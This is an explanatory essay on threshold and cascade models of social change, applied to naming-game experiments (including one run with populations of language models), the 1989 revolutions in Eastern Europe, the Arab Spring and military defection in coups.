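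If many people support a ruler mainly because he seems popular, his government could face a cascade even if hardly anyone had been hiding their opposition. An honest secret ballot a month before the collapse would show him with a comfortable majority. Buckley and colleagues argue that this kind of popularity is fragile, because people may withdraw their support as soon as they think others are doing so. Persuasion can then be quick, as in Lohmann's model.

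But a cascade still needs strong enough feedback. Suppose that reading about Putin's low ratings lowered people's estimates of his support by 16 points and their own support by 8. Each point of support he lost would then lead to the loss of another half a point. An initial loss of 8 points would lead to further losses of 4, 2, 1 and so on, for a total of 16 points. As with turnout in Granovetter's model, the losses would keep growing only if each lost point led to the loss of more than one further point. Buckley and colleagues report how far support fell but not how far people's estimates did, so we can't tell from their results whether the feedback in Russia was that strong.

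### Husbands in Riyadh

In Saudi Arabia, correcting a false belief about other people's opinions changed what families did. Until recently few Saudi women worked outside the home, and husbands had a large say in whether their wives could. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood.

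In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Most of them underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group, then let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would help her find a job. About 32% of the men who had learned the true figure chose the job service, compared with 23% of the rest.

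Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. In the group that had learned the true figure, 16% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. They were also more likely to say their wives had been to an interview (6% compared with 1%). The difference in how many wives had such jobs was not statistically significant, and all of these figures come from the husbands' own reports.

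This is close to what Kuran describes, because most of the Saudi men already favoured women working and mainly needed to learn that others did too. But in the Hong Kong experiment, students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought became less likely to go. One reason may be that a march can succeed without any particular student, while a family gets a second income only if the wife herself works. The Saudi men also risked gossip and lost respect, which are much smaller dangers than prison.

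### Tipping a group in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set the rewards and see whether a group tips where the theory predicts. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli did this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people.

In each round, the computer paired people up and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for the face, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but before long everyone in it was using the same name.

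The researchers then added a *committed minority* of confederates who always used one alternative name, whatever their partners did. Most of the others adopted that name when the confederates made up about 25% of the group or more, but hardly anyone did when there were fewer. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, standard economic theory had implied that it would take 51% to start the change.

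A committed minority can win because of lucky streaks. Suppose people use whichever name they have met more often in their last five rounds. If 25% of the group uses the new name, about one person in ten will, by chance, have met it in at least three of those rounds. Those people switch, which makes the new name slightly more common and further streaks more likely. In a large group that mixes at random, the new name takes over once the committed minority is bigger than about 16.5%. If people instead remember twelve rounds and choose at random when there is a tie, streaks are rarer and the minority has to reach about 24%.

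Centola's players had no reason to prefer one name to another, unlike people deciding whether to abandon a government. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed what people in their experimental societies preferred, so that more and more of them would gain by breaking with the old norm. Anyone who did so was penalized. In 96% of the societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change.

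The participants who started the change tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more than the others. When participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high, and norms that were bad for everyone persisted even without coercion from an authority.

A simplified calculation shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose that following the new norm is worth b to you, and that you lose k whenever you meet someone who follows the other norm. If a share s of people already follow the new one, switching pays when:

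b − k(1 − s) > −ks

s > (1 − b/k)/2

If b is half of the penalty k, you switch once 25% of people have. If k then doubles, you wait until 37.5% have. If b is greater than k, you switch even if no one else has.

The 96% success rate is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict a revolution, because the experimenters chose the rewards and therefore knew them. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni and colleagues explain that outside the laboratory it is hard to know whether a norm still reflects what people want or has persisted after they stopped supporting it.

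### Groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) later replaced the people in the naming game with copies of language models. Most groups had 24 copies, which chose from ten letters of the alphabet instead of typing names. Each prompt gave a copy its score and the results of its last five rounds, but didn't mention that the copy belonged to a group. The team tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all much weaker than current models.

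Every group settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also settled on one. But some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies showed no preference at the start. In games with only two options, the bias appeared by a copy's third round. When copies had seen the same history with the letters swapped, their responses were not swapped in the same way. These small differences built up over many rounds.

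Ashery and colleagues then added committed copies that always used the losing letter. As in the human groups, a large enough minority converted everyone else, while a smaller one left the group divided. The critical share varied with the model and the letter. It took a larger minority to convert a group that had settled on the letter it tended to favour than one that had settled on the other letter.

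Critics objected that the models might be reproducing experiments described in their training data, and the researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The uneven results support the researchers, since a model repeating the published 25% should give the same figure for either letter. The experiment is still poor evidence about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that recent assessments have found language models inconsistent and biased when used to simulate societies. The experiment is better evidence about how groups of AI systems might behave, and it suggests that testing one copy of a model may not reveal what a group of copies will agree on.

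### Why 25% is not a rule for politics

Estimates of the critical share vary widely. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models with estimates of 10% to 40%. Some researchers propose 30% to 40% for the treatment of women in corporate leadership. Others have reported linguistic and social changes that began with 0.3% of the population. The often-quoted "3.5% rule" differs from these estimates because it counts people who took part in past protest campaigns.

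The size of the committed minority needed to tip a convention also depends on how people meet. Centola's players met in random pairs. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, a 2022 study of the naming game found that the critical share changes when people meet in groups. Some sudden changes need no committed minority. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshakes, which became inappropriate almost overnight when Covid-19 arrived.

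In politics, the government can also change the rewards. It can raise k for anyone who joins the opposition, and it can jail the committed minority. Centola's confederates couldn't be jailed, and they never got tired or frightened. A quarter of Russia's adults is more than 25 million people, and all of them would have to oppose the government openly whatever happened to them.

Governments also have committed supporters, which the naming experiments left out. In the version of the game with a five-round memory, if 10% of people always use the old name, the new name needs a committed minority of about 18% to take over, instead of 16.5%. If 25% always use the old name, there is no tipping point. As the minority promoting the new name grows from 20% to 25%, total use of the name rises steeply, from 27% to 50%, but without a sudden jump. A government with that many unshakeable supporters could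 still lose its majority, but it would have more warning.

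## Eastern Europe in 1989

In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the leader of East Germany, said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. It opened that November. By the following spring, communist parties had also given up their monopoly on power in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and a firing squad had shot the dictator of Romania.

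Researchers can follow a cascade most closely in East Germany, because people there demonstrated in the same city on the same day of the week for months.

### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

The border with the West first opened in Hungary, where East Germans could travel on holiday. Hungarian soldiers began taking down the fence on the Austrian border in May 1989. On 19 August hundreds of East Germans escaped to Austria during the Pan-European Picnic, a gathering at the border, and on 11 September Hungary let those still in the country leave.

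Churches were among the few places in East Germany where critics of the government could meet. In Leipzig, St Nicholas Church had held Monday prayers for peace since the early 1980s. On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Three weeks later about 5,000 people marched on the city's ring road for the first time. The police seem to have been too surprised to intervene, and Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989* records that the marchers turned back "for no apparent reason".

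The government meant to stop the march of 9 October. Three days earlier, a Leipzig newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism "with weapon in hand" if necessary. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* describes the preparations. Honecker ordered local party leaders to prevent further riots. About 8,000 policemen, soldiers, militiamen and secret police stood ready, and the party told another 5,000 members and officials to argue with the demonstrators. The police expected up to 50,000 people.

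About 70,000 people joined the Leipzig march, by the usual count. Officials in Berlin watched on a silent live feed as tens of thousands of people appeared within a quarter of an hour. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's permission to protect his own men instead of attacking the march. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* gives the decisive role to the acting local party secretary, who could not reach Honecker by telephone and himself revoked the order to intervene. In Hertle's account, the secretary revoked it just after the minister had decided. The secretary had also asked Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, what to do, but by the time Krenz rang back, the march had passed the point where the police planned to break it up.

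Many of the militiamen had already chosen to stay away. Hertle reports that five of their companies had turned out at 40% to 58% of full strength.

West German television, which most East Germans could receive, spread the news. After the next march, on 16 October, East German newspapers reported a demonstration plainly for the first time, mentioning "tens of thousands of citizens" and praising the restraint on both sides. The coverage made the march common knowledge and showed readers that marching had become much safer. Honecker lost his post on 18 October, and the Wall opened on 9 November.

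### A number that four people made up

| Monday in 1989 | Usual figure | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | |
| 25 September | 5,000 | |
| 9 October | 70,000 | 124,500 to 166,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 | |
| 23 October | 320,000 | 250,000 |
| 6 November | over 300,000 | |

The higher estimate for 9 October comes from the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*. His team surveyed Leipzig's residents in late 1990, and 320 of the 1,225 who answered (26%) said they had marched that day. That share would be about 115,000 residents aged 15 or over, not counting anyone from out of town. Opp and a colleague then measured the area the crowd had filled, 41,500 square metres, and judged from photographs that three or four people stood on each square metre.

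The figure of 70,000 turned out to have no basis. Journalists had telephoned the parish office that evening and asked for a number. One of the four activists there guessed 50,000 and another 90,000, so they settled on a figure in between. They kept estimating in much the same way every Monday, and one of them remembered a contact in Berlin telling them that each figure had to be higher than the last.

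Opp's estimate isn't certain either. People may falsely remember attending a famous event, although his respondents answered in sealed envelopes and were honest enough about another awkward subject, their past membership of the SED. The estimate from the photographs depends heavily on crowd density. If the average across the whole area was only two people per square metre, the crowd would have been 83,000.

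The usual turnout figures for Leipzig are good evidence that protest went from rare to enormous in about six weeks, but they can't show the shape of the growth curve. When plotted, they appear to accelerate much as turnout does in Granovetter's model. However, if 130,000 people marched on 9 October and 120,000 a week later, turnout did not grow that week. The figure of 320,000 for 23 October equals 60% of Leipzig's population, so either a great many people came from elsewhere or the figure is too high.

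The invented figures may still have affected actual turnout. In Kuran's model, people respond to the turnout they expect, and most East Germans knew about Leipzig only from West German broadcasts.

### Why the marches faded

Leipzig's residents demonstrated on 42 Mondays between September 1989 and April 1991, in five cycles. The first lasted thirteen weeks and ended just before Christmas. The second ran from January to 12 March 1990, and three shorter ones followed.

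In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann argues that the demonstrations slowly died out because once everybody knew how bad the government was, people learned little from another march. The basic threshold model can't explain such a decline.

A simpler explanation is that the marchers had won. The border was open, the SED's leadership resigned on 3 December, and the second cycle ended six days before the country's first free election. The marches brought information and victory in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from their decline which mattered more. Some of the most damaging information also came after turnout had peaked. In the second half of November, East Germans learned about the comforts their leaders had enjoyed in a guarded forest settlement.

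### Kuran's explanation

Kuran applied his theory to these events in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

Nearly everyone was surprised, as his theory predicts. The interior ministry had planned for a crowd of 50,000. The activists in the Leipzig parish office were astonished when they looked out of the window. The historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote that "almost no one imagined" the government and the opposition in Poland could come to terms so quickly.

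Most ordinary citizens did not foresee the revolution either. In February and March 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked a sample of East Germans on Kuran's behalf whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes. Another 18% said they had expected it but not so soon, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Given hindsight bias, the true share who were surprised may have been even higher.

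Surprise at the revolutions does not by itself show that people had been hiding their preferences, because East Germans would have been just as surprised if they had sincerely supported the government in 1988 and changed their minds in 1989. To tell these explanations apart, Kuran needed to know what people had privately thought beforehand, but communist governments restricted access to that information. Every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion warned researchers that it was not meant "even for your friends and acquaintances".

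Confidential surveys by a youth research institute in Leipzig suggest that young East Germans' attachment to their state fell sharply in the second half of the 1980s. Private opinion therefore also changed, over several years, before public opinion changed in a few weeks.

East Germany's election of 18 March 1990 was its first honest secret ballot. Conservatives who promised rapid unification with West Germany won easily. The SED's successor won 16% of the vote, and an alliance that included New Forum, the best-known opposition group of the previous autumn, won only 3%. Hundreds of thousands of protesters had agreed that the old leaders should go, but their protests had not shown what most of them wanted next.

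### The Soviet guarantee

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans rebelled, and Soviet tanks put down the uprising. Soviet troops did the same in Hungary in 1956 and ended a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. By 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was no longer willing to send them. This may be the most important cause of the revolutions, because it explains why so many governments fell in the same year after surviving decades of similar discontent. Kuran's theory can't explain that timing without some outside change that affected all of these countries.

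The two explanations are compatible. If Soviet tanks are less likely to come, opposition is safer and everyone's threshold falls. But Honecker still had thousands of armed men, and people could not be sure that Gorbachev was sincere. The historian Gale Stokes, in *Scholar Interviews*, recalls enormous scepticism about him in official circles. In Leipzig people feared a "Chinese solution", since the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing four months earlier.

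Gorbachev's restraint may also have depended on the speed of the cascade. Kuran suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the Red Army.

### Leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman called the two ways of responding to a bad organisation "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining). He originally expected exit to weaken voice, because the most discontented people leave first. For decades this suited the East German government, which sent many of its critics to the West. But in 1989 departures and protests grew together, and Hirschman examined why in a 1993 essay that civilresistance.info's *German Democratic Republic* lists among the most cited on the subject.

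Emigration can slow a cascade by removing people who might have started it, but it can also speed one up by providing evidence of discontent that a government can't easily hide. A nurse who doesn't return from her holiday in Hungary has given up her flat, her job and her friends, so her colleagues can be fairly sure that her discontent is real. When thousands do the same in one summer, those who stay learn how unhappy other people are without anyone having to protest.

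This explains why protest grew in September, and why East Germany moved before Czechoslovakia, whose people had no equivalent of West Germany to give them citizenship. It doesn't explain why people who could have left chanted "We're staying here" instead.

### Bargains in Poland and Hungary

Poland's transition began with talks between the government and Solidarity, an independent trade union. Solidarity had about ten million members before the government banned it in 1981, so Poles already knew that millions of others opposed the communists. The government agreed to the talks after a series of strikes in 1988, and then agreed to a partly free election in June 1989. Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 seats in the senate.

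In Hungary, reformers within the party negotiated their own exit from power after large marches in the spring. Neither Hungary nor Poland needed a sudden revelation of hidden opposition. Bargaining, unlike a theory of cascades, explains why these two governments gave way first and with so little drama. Even so, the size of Solidarity's victory surprised both sides, probably because voters could express opposition in a polling booth that some of them still hid elsewhere.

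### Collapse inside the ruling party

The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* that most accounts of 1989 pay too much attention to dissidents, who were few and badly organised outside Poland. The people who ran the state, whom Kotkin calls the "uncivil society", were numerous and organised. But they had borrowed heavily from Western banks, could not match Western living standards and had lost confidence in the system. In his account, they gave up in something like a bank run.

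The SED had 2.3 million members in a country of about 16 million people. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) cites research by Sabine Pannen that shows how far the party had decayed from within. Many members wanted change but did not dare to protest on their own initiative. The political scientist Adam Przeworski thought party officials failed to defend themselves because they no longer believed their own words, and that a person must believe strongly in something to shoot for it.

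Kotkin's account explains why a state with enough weapons to stop a march did not use them, which the other accounts leave open. But demoralised officials had governed East Germany for years, and on the afternoon of 9 October they were still prepared to use force. In Hertle's judgement, the unexpected size of the crowd broke their will. A bank run is itself a cascade, so Kotkin and Kuran differ less over the mechanism than over whose change of behaviour mattered most.

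### Who marched, and why

For *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, including marchers, and 209 members of opposition groups in 1990. Political discontent mattered more than economic discontent, and people were more likely to march if they were both discontented and thought they could make a difference. No central organisation summoned the marchers. Anyone who wanted to protest knew that others would be near St Nicholas Church at about five o'clock on a Monday, and could go with friends.

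Opp and his colleagues' account is the only one of these explanations that explains why one resident marched while her neighbour stayed indoors. It also explains how people coordinated without leaders. Its weak point is the claim that people march because they overestimate their personal influence.

Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, praised their work but attacked this part of it. By 1990 everyone knew the marches had succeeded, so people who had taken part would naturally say they had expected to make a difference. She called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". In addition, the survey showed only that people thought they had some influence, not that they overestimated it.

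Lohmann added a small model to show that people can rebel without overestimating their influence. Ten people would each gain 1 if the regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If everyone judges their influence correctly, there are three equilibria, in which each person's chance of revolting is 0%, 3.6% or 28.2%. If everyone overestimates their influence by a tenth, the chances become 0%, 3.2% and 29.7%. In the second equilibrium, then, overestimating their influence makes people slightly less likely to revolt.

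Lohmann's ten-person example is hard to apply to Leipzig, which had 440,000 residents aged 15 or over. If the regime would have fallen once 70,000 of them marched, one person's chance of being the decisive marcher was at most about 1 in 600, however many people were expected. With costs spread as in Lohmann's example, only some 700 people would have found marching worthwhile. Lohmann accepts that huge crowds are the real challenge for this kind of theory. In his reply, Opp insisted that the protesters had overestimated their chances and that survey data are better evidence of their attitudes than a formal model. He seems to be right that some further motive is necessary, but a survey taken after the victory can't establish that it was overconfidence, and Kuran's integrity term would explain the marches equally well.

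Social pressure from neighbours is another possible explanation for turnout, but it works best in villages. Saxonberg (1999) points out in *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* that in Czechoslovakia, nobody in Prague or Brno could keep track of who was missing from a crowd of hundreds of thousands.

More recent research suggests that the revolution was less spontaneous outside Leipzig. In *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange traced the careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors and compared their connections with weekly protest records from 645 towns. If a town's pastor had a personal tie to a town with protests, the chance of a protest there the following week rose by 4.9 percentage points, an increase of more than 60%. Rebellious pastors might have chosen rebellious towns, so the team used ties from pastors' first posts, which the church usually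 assigned. They estimate that without these networks there would have been 380 protests in ten weeks instead of 566.

These were long ties, which Centola and Macy would expect to spread protest poorly. The pastors may have been an exception because each had a congregation, so one trusted telephone call could reach a roomful of people who already knew one another.

### Romania

Romania is the hardest case for all of these explanations. Nicolae Ceaușescu had kept his distance from Moscow, so he had never relied on Soviet troops as much as other Eastern European leaders had. He did not negotiate, and his forces fired on protesters.

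On 15 December 1989 the Securitate, Romania's secret police, came to evict László Tőkés, a pastor from the Hungarian minority, from his home in Timișoara. Supporters gathered outside and the crowd grew. Soldiers fired on it, but people kept coming back, some chanting that they would die and be free. Ivanes recounts in *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* that by 20 December the army had stopped firing and the demonstrators held the city.

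State media reported nothing, but Romanians heard about the killings in Timișoara on Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station. They listened at home, so they couldn't see how others had taken the news. On 21 December, Ceaușescu called a mass rally in the centre of Bucharest to show that he had public support. Part of the crowd began to jeer, and both the rest of the crowd and people watching live on television could see it. Disorder spread to the other large cities, and a night of shooting failed to stop it. The army changed sides the next morning and Ceaușescu fled. Soldiers executed him and his wife on Christmas Day.

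So far this looks like a cascade, and it overcame far more violence than East Germans faced. But the people who took power did not come from the crowd. Ion Iliescu, a former member of the party's central committee whom Ceaușescu had pushed aside, formed a National Salvation Front and addressed the country as "comrades". Second- and third-rank officials, retired generals and Securitate officers had been plotting against Ceaușescu for some time. Many Romanians have called the events a coup or a stolen revolution.

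A parliamentary commission later concluded that there had been both a popular uprising and a plot. Its president, who used a word that Ivanes translates as "revocoup", found no connection between the two and concluded that the plotters moved only after the crowds had brought Ceaușescu down. If that is correct, the cascade explains why he fell that week, and the decay of the ruling party explains who replaced him. Ivanes warns that no Romanian government has tried very hard to find out what happened, and Iliescu's supporters had good reason to prefer an account in which the people acted first.

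Romania is also a partial exception to the general failure to predict the revolutions of 1989. Early that year the political scientist Vladimir Tismaneanu wrote that a party coup was quite possible and named Iliescu as a likely successor. He could observe factions and careers within the party, but the uprising depended on the thresholds at which people in Timișoara would join a protest, and he could not observe those.

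### From one country to the next

Stokes says in *Why did the revolutions of 1989 happen so fast?* that most East Europeans could not imagine change until about June or July 1989. Poles had just voted against communists, and no tanks had come. East Germans saw that they could leave, and Hungarians saw that they could have round-table talks too. Students in Prague began their own revolution eight days after the Berlin Wall opened.

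News from abroad can change what people expect even if it contains nothing new about their own country. A Czech who learned in November that the East German government had given way had reason to think hers would too, and so did everyone she knew. In the example based on Granovetter's model with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, a fall of half a percentage point in the average threshold was enough to set off a cascade, and a revolution in a neighbouring country could easily lower the average by that much.

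Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2018), in *Coupled catastrophes*, put this into a general model. Let x be the level of protest in one country and y the level in another, on a scale where negative numbers mean quiet and positive numbers mean revolt. They change over time as follows:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + a

dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + σx

The variables a and b stand for the slow build-up of pressure in the first and second countries, and σ for how strongly the first influences the second. On its own, a quiet country tips into revolt when its pressure passes about 0.385. With σ at 0.1, a quiet neighbour raises the second country's tipping point to about 0.44. When the first country tips, x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 and the second country's tipping point drops to about 0.27. If the second country's pressure is between 0.27 and 0.44, it tips immediately, although nothing has changed at home. If its pressure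 is 0.2, it stays quiet but is now much closer to revolt.

A revolution can also "hop" over a country. Suppose a third country is influenced only by the second. A revolt in the first unsettles the second a little without tipping it, and that may be enough to tip the third. With the same numbers, and a second country under no pressure of its own, the first country's revolt shifts the third's tipping point only about a twentieth as much as it shifts the second's, so the third must already be very close to revolt. Brummitt and colleagues tested the model on the Arab Spring, where protests mostly spread between neighbouring or closely connected countries but sometimes seemed to hop.

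The model leaves out that rulers also watch their neighbours. Stokes thinks the East German leadership saw Poland's election as a serious threat, and a frightened government may raise penalties for dissent enough to cancel the effect on thresholds.

Influence between countries is also hard to distinguish from a common cause. Gorbachev's new policy reached every country in the bloc, so several governments might have fallen at about the same time even if people in each country had known nothing about the others. In Bulgaria, Todor Zhivkov lost power on 10 November, the day after the Wall opened, but his colleagues had been planning to remove him for months, so the timing alone doesn't show that one collapse caused the other.

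## The Arab Spring and after: when soldiers and officials change sides

A crowd can show that a ruler has lost public support, but he stays in power as long as soldiers and police obey him. The security forces stood aside in Leipzig in October 1989, and the Romanian army changed sides that December. In the Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, some armies abandoned their presidents while others fired on the crowds.

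*Defection* is the withdrawal of obedience or support by a soldier, official or party member. The political scientist Eva Bellin compared the uprisings while several were still going on. She argues in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* that the survival of every Arab government that faced mass protest depended on whether the army would shoot. The police could deal with a few hundred demonstrators, but only the army had enough men and heavy weapons to stop tens of thousands.

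### Four armies in 2011

In Tunisia, the police shot at protesters from the start, sometimes from rooftops. By mid-January 2011, reports put the death toll at 78, and a Tunisian commission later counted 338 dead for the whole uprising. On 13 January a video spread online showing soldiers refusing to fire and apparently standing between the police and a crowd. The next day more than 10,000 people filled the main avenue of Tunis. The army told President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali that it would not protect him, and he fled the country.

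Bellin writes that the army commander, General Rachid Ammar, refused to shoot. Later Tunisian accounts dispute whether Ben Ali ever ordered him to. The answer made little difference to someone deciding whether to march on 14 January, because the video had already convinced people that the soldiers would not fire.

Egyptians began their own mass protests on 25 January. By the 29th soldiers were guarding government buildings and leaving the demonstrators alone. Two days later a military spokesman promised on state television that soldiers would not attack the people, and acknowledged that the protesters' demands were legitimate. The broadcast made the army's restraint common knowledge. People felt safe enough to bring their children to Tahrir Square in Cairo, except on two days when the government sent thugs to attack the crowd. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. An official inquiry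 counted at least 846 deaths.

In both countries, signs that soldiers would hold back made protest safer and brought out more people, and the larger crowds made it harder for the army to attack.

In Bahrain, no wave of defections began. The royal family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia. Protesters occupied a roundabout in the capital, Manama, in February. The army was loyal but small, so the king asked his neighbours for help, and on 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived. Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout two days later. An independent commission of inquiry attributed 35 deaths to the unrest up to mid-April.

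Syria's protests began in March 2011, after police in the southern city of Deraa arrested schoolboys for writing slogans against the government. President Bashar al-Assad belongs to the Alawite minority, while most Syrians and most ordinary soldiers are Sunni. He therefore relied on mainly Alawite units to shoot at protesters. Bellin, who finished writing that October, thought Assad could survive if the uprising stayed small and scattered, but would be in mortal danger if he had to use the rest of the army.

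The uprising in Syria spread, and tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, usually alone or in small groups. But Assad kept enough officers and loyal units to go on fighting. Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah sent fighters, and Russia began bombing his opponents in September 2015. The UN human rights office estimated that more than 306,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war.

### What makes an army defect

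Generals ordered to fire on a crowd have to consider the army's own interests, including the public's respect and the soldiers' obedience. Killing peaceful civilians threatens both, especially when the crowd is large and looks like the soldiers' own families. A square full of parents and students is also much harder to describe as a danger to the nation than a few armed men are.

Bellin also considers whether officers could expect to keep their careers without the ruler. She calls an army *institutionalised* if it promotes people for their performance, follows fixed rules and has an identity of its own. Its generals can imagine working for the next government. An army is *patrimonial* if its commanders owe their positions to ties of family, sect, friendship or corrupt business with the ruler. Those commanders may lose everything when he falls, so they have a reason to shoot protesters.

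Tunisia's army was small, professional and uninvolved in the president's business deals. Bahrain's army was tied to the king by family and sect, and could present the Shia protesters as allies of Iran. Libya's army was organised along tribal lines. Units from Benghazi refused to fire on people there while other units stayed loyal to Muammar Gaddafi, and civil war followed.

One reason to take this explanation seriously is that Bellin classified the armies before the uprisings. In a 2004 article, she rated the Tunisian and Egyptian armies as highly institutionalised and the Syrian army as patrimonial.

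Egypt is the least clear of the four cases. Its army was professional, but it also ran large businesses under the government's protection, so its generals had reasons both to keep Mubarak and to drop him. Bellin admits that the outcome was uncertain until the end. She adds that the United States, which paid for much of the army's equipment, signalled that it would not accept a massacre.

The Egyptian army's restraint did not last. In July 2013 it removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, after huge demonstrations against him. On 14 August soldiers and police broke up a sit-in by his supporters in Cairo, and Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 deaths. The army was no less professional than in 2011, but its generals were now defending a government they had installed, and many Egyptians regarded the protesters as enemies. A professional army can abandon a ruler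 more easily than a patrimonial one can, but it may still be willing to fire on protesters.

### Protesting without safety in numbers

Bellin examined what started the protests as well as what decided their outcome. In Tunisia and Egypt she found old grievances, an event that aroused strong feelings, a belief that protesting had become fairly safe, and social media and satellite television. None of these was necessary or sufficient elsewhere. People in Algeria, Morocco and Jordan had similar grievances and watched the same broadcasts, but did not threaten their governments. Yemen had an enormous uprising even though far fewer people there used social media.

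Syria is the hardest case for a threshold model to explain, because soldiers repeatedly shot at the crowds and people kept coming back. Bellin thinks the victories in Tunisia and Egypt gave Syrians hope that outweighed their calculation of the risk. They compared themselves with people who shared their language and history, which would also explain why the protests reached Yemen but not the African countries just south of Egypt.

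If this is right, some Syrians drew the wrong lesson from a country with a very different army. The threshold model can allow for such mistakes, because people act on what they expect, but it doesn't explain why hope would survive the first massacre. Outrage at the killings may explain that better.

In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020 and found a break in the trend at the Arab Spring in autocracies and weak democracies. Protest movements typically spread from place to place, rose to a sharp peak and then faded.

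### Who ended up ruling

Tunisians elected an assembly in 2011, adopted a new constitution in 2014 and for several years had the only democracy to come out of the uprisings. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament while soldiers kept its members out of the building. He has ruled largely alone since. In Egypt, generals governed for sixteen months before Morsi's election, and one of them, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, has been president since 2014. Bahrain still has the same king, and Assad stayed in power in Syria until December 2024.

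Foreign Affairs' *Why Democracy Stalled in the Middle East?* describes the old order as returning within a few years, in some places more repressive than before. The political scientist Lucan Way had already compared the Arab uprisings with Eastern Europe in *The Lessons of 1989* (2011), written while the uprisings were still going on. He expected that more rulers would survive than in Eastern Europe, and that fewer of the countries whose rulers fell would become democracies.

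Some scholars think the state of each government before 2011 mattered more than what happened during the protests. According to Good Authority's *Why the modest harvest of the Arab Spring*, whether a government survived depended on the revenue and repressive capacity it already had, with foreign intervention as the main exception. Libya's rebels, for example, had NATO air support.

The region's kings survived the Arab Spring better than its presidents. *Resilient Royals* (Yom and Gause, 2012) credits their survival to broad coalitions of supporters, oil money and foreign patrons, rather than to any special reverence for kings. Bahrain's monarchy had a narrower coalition than most of its neighbours, but its patron, Saudi Arabia, sent troops across the causeway between the two countries in 2011.

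### Each officer watches the others

An army consists of officers who each have to guess what the others will do. A colonel who refuses an order may be executed if he acts alone, but he may be honored by the next government if everyone else refuses too.

For his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined military coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins.

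A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer gains 2 points for being on the winning side. He loses 30 if he joins a coup that fails, and 10 if he defends a president who falls. If q is the probability that the coup succeeds, he is undecided when:

2q − 30(1 − q) = 2(1 − q) − 10q

q = 32/44, or about 73%

An officer who privately detests the president and one who admires him might each value acting on their opinion at 10 points. Staying loyal also becomes less attractive when it means firing on a peaceful crowd. The last column includes an assumed penalty of 12 points for shame and fear of a later trial.

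| Officer's private view | Confidence needed to join a coup | Confidence needed if loyalty means firing on a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Detests the president | 50% | 23% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 45% |
| Admires the president | 95% | 68% |

If everyone thinks a coup has a 30% chance of succeeding, nobody joins it, not even the officers who detest the president. If a broadcast then persuades them that the chance is 80%, those officers and the indifferent ones join. Their support may make the broadcast true, even if it was a lie when it aired.

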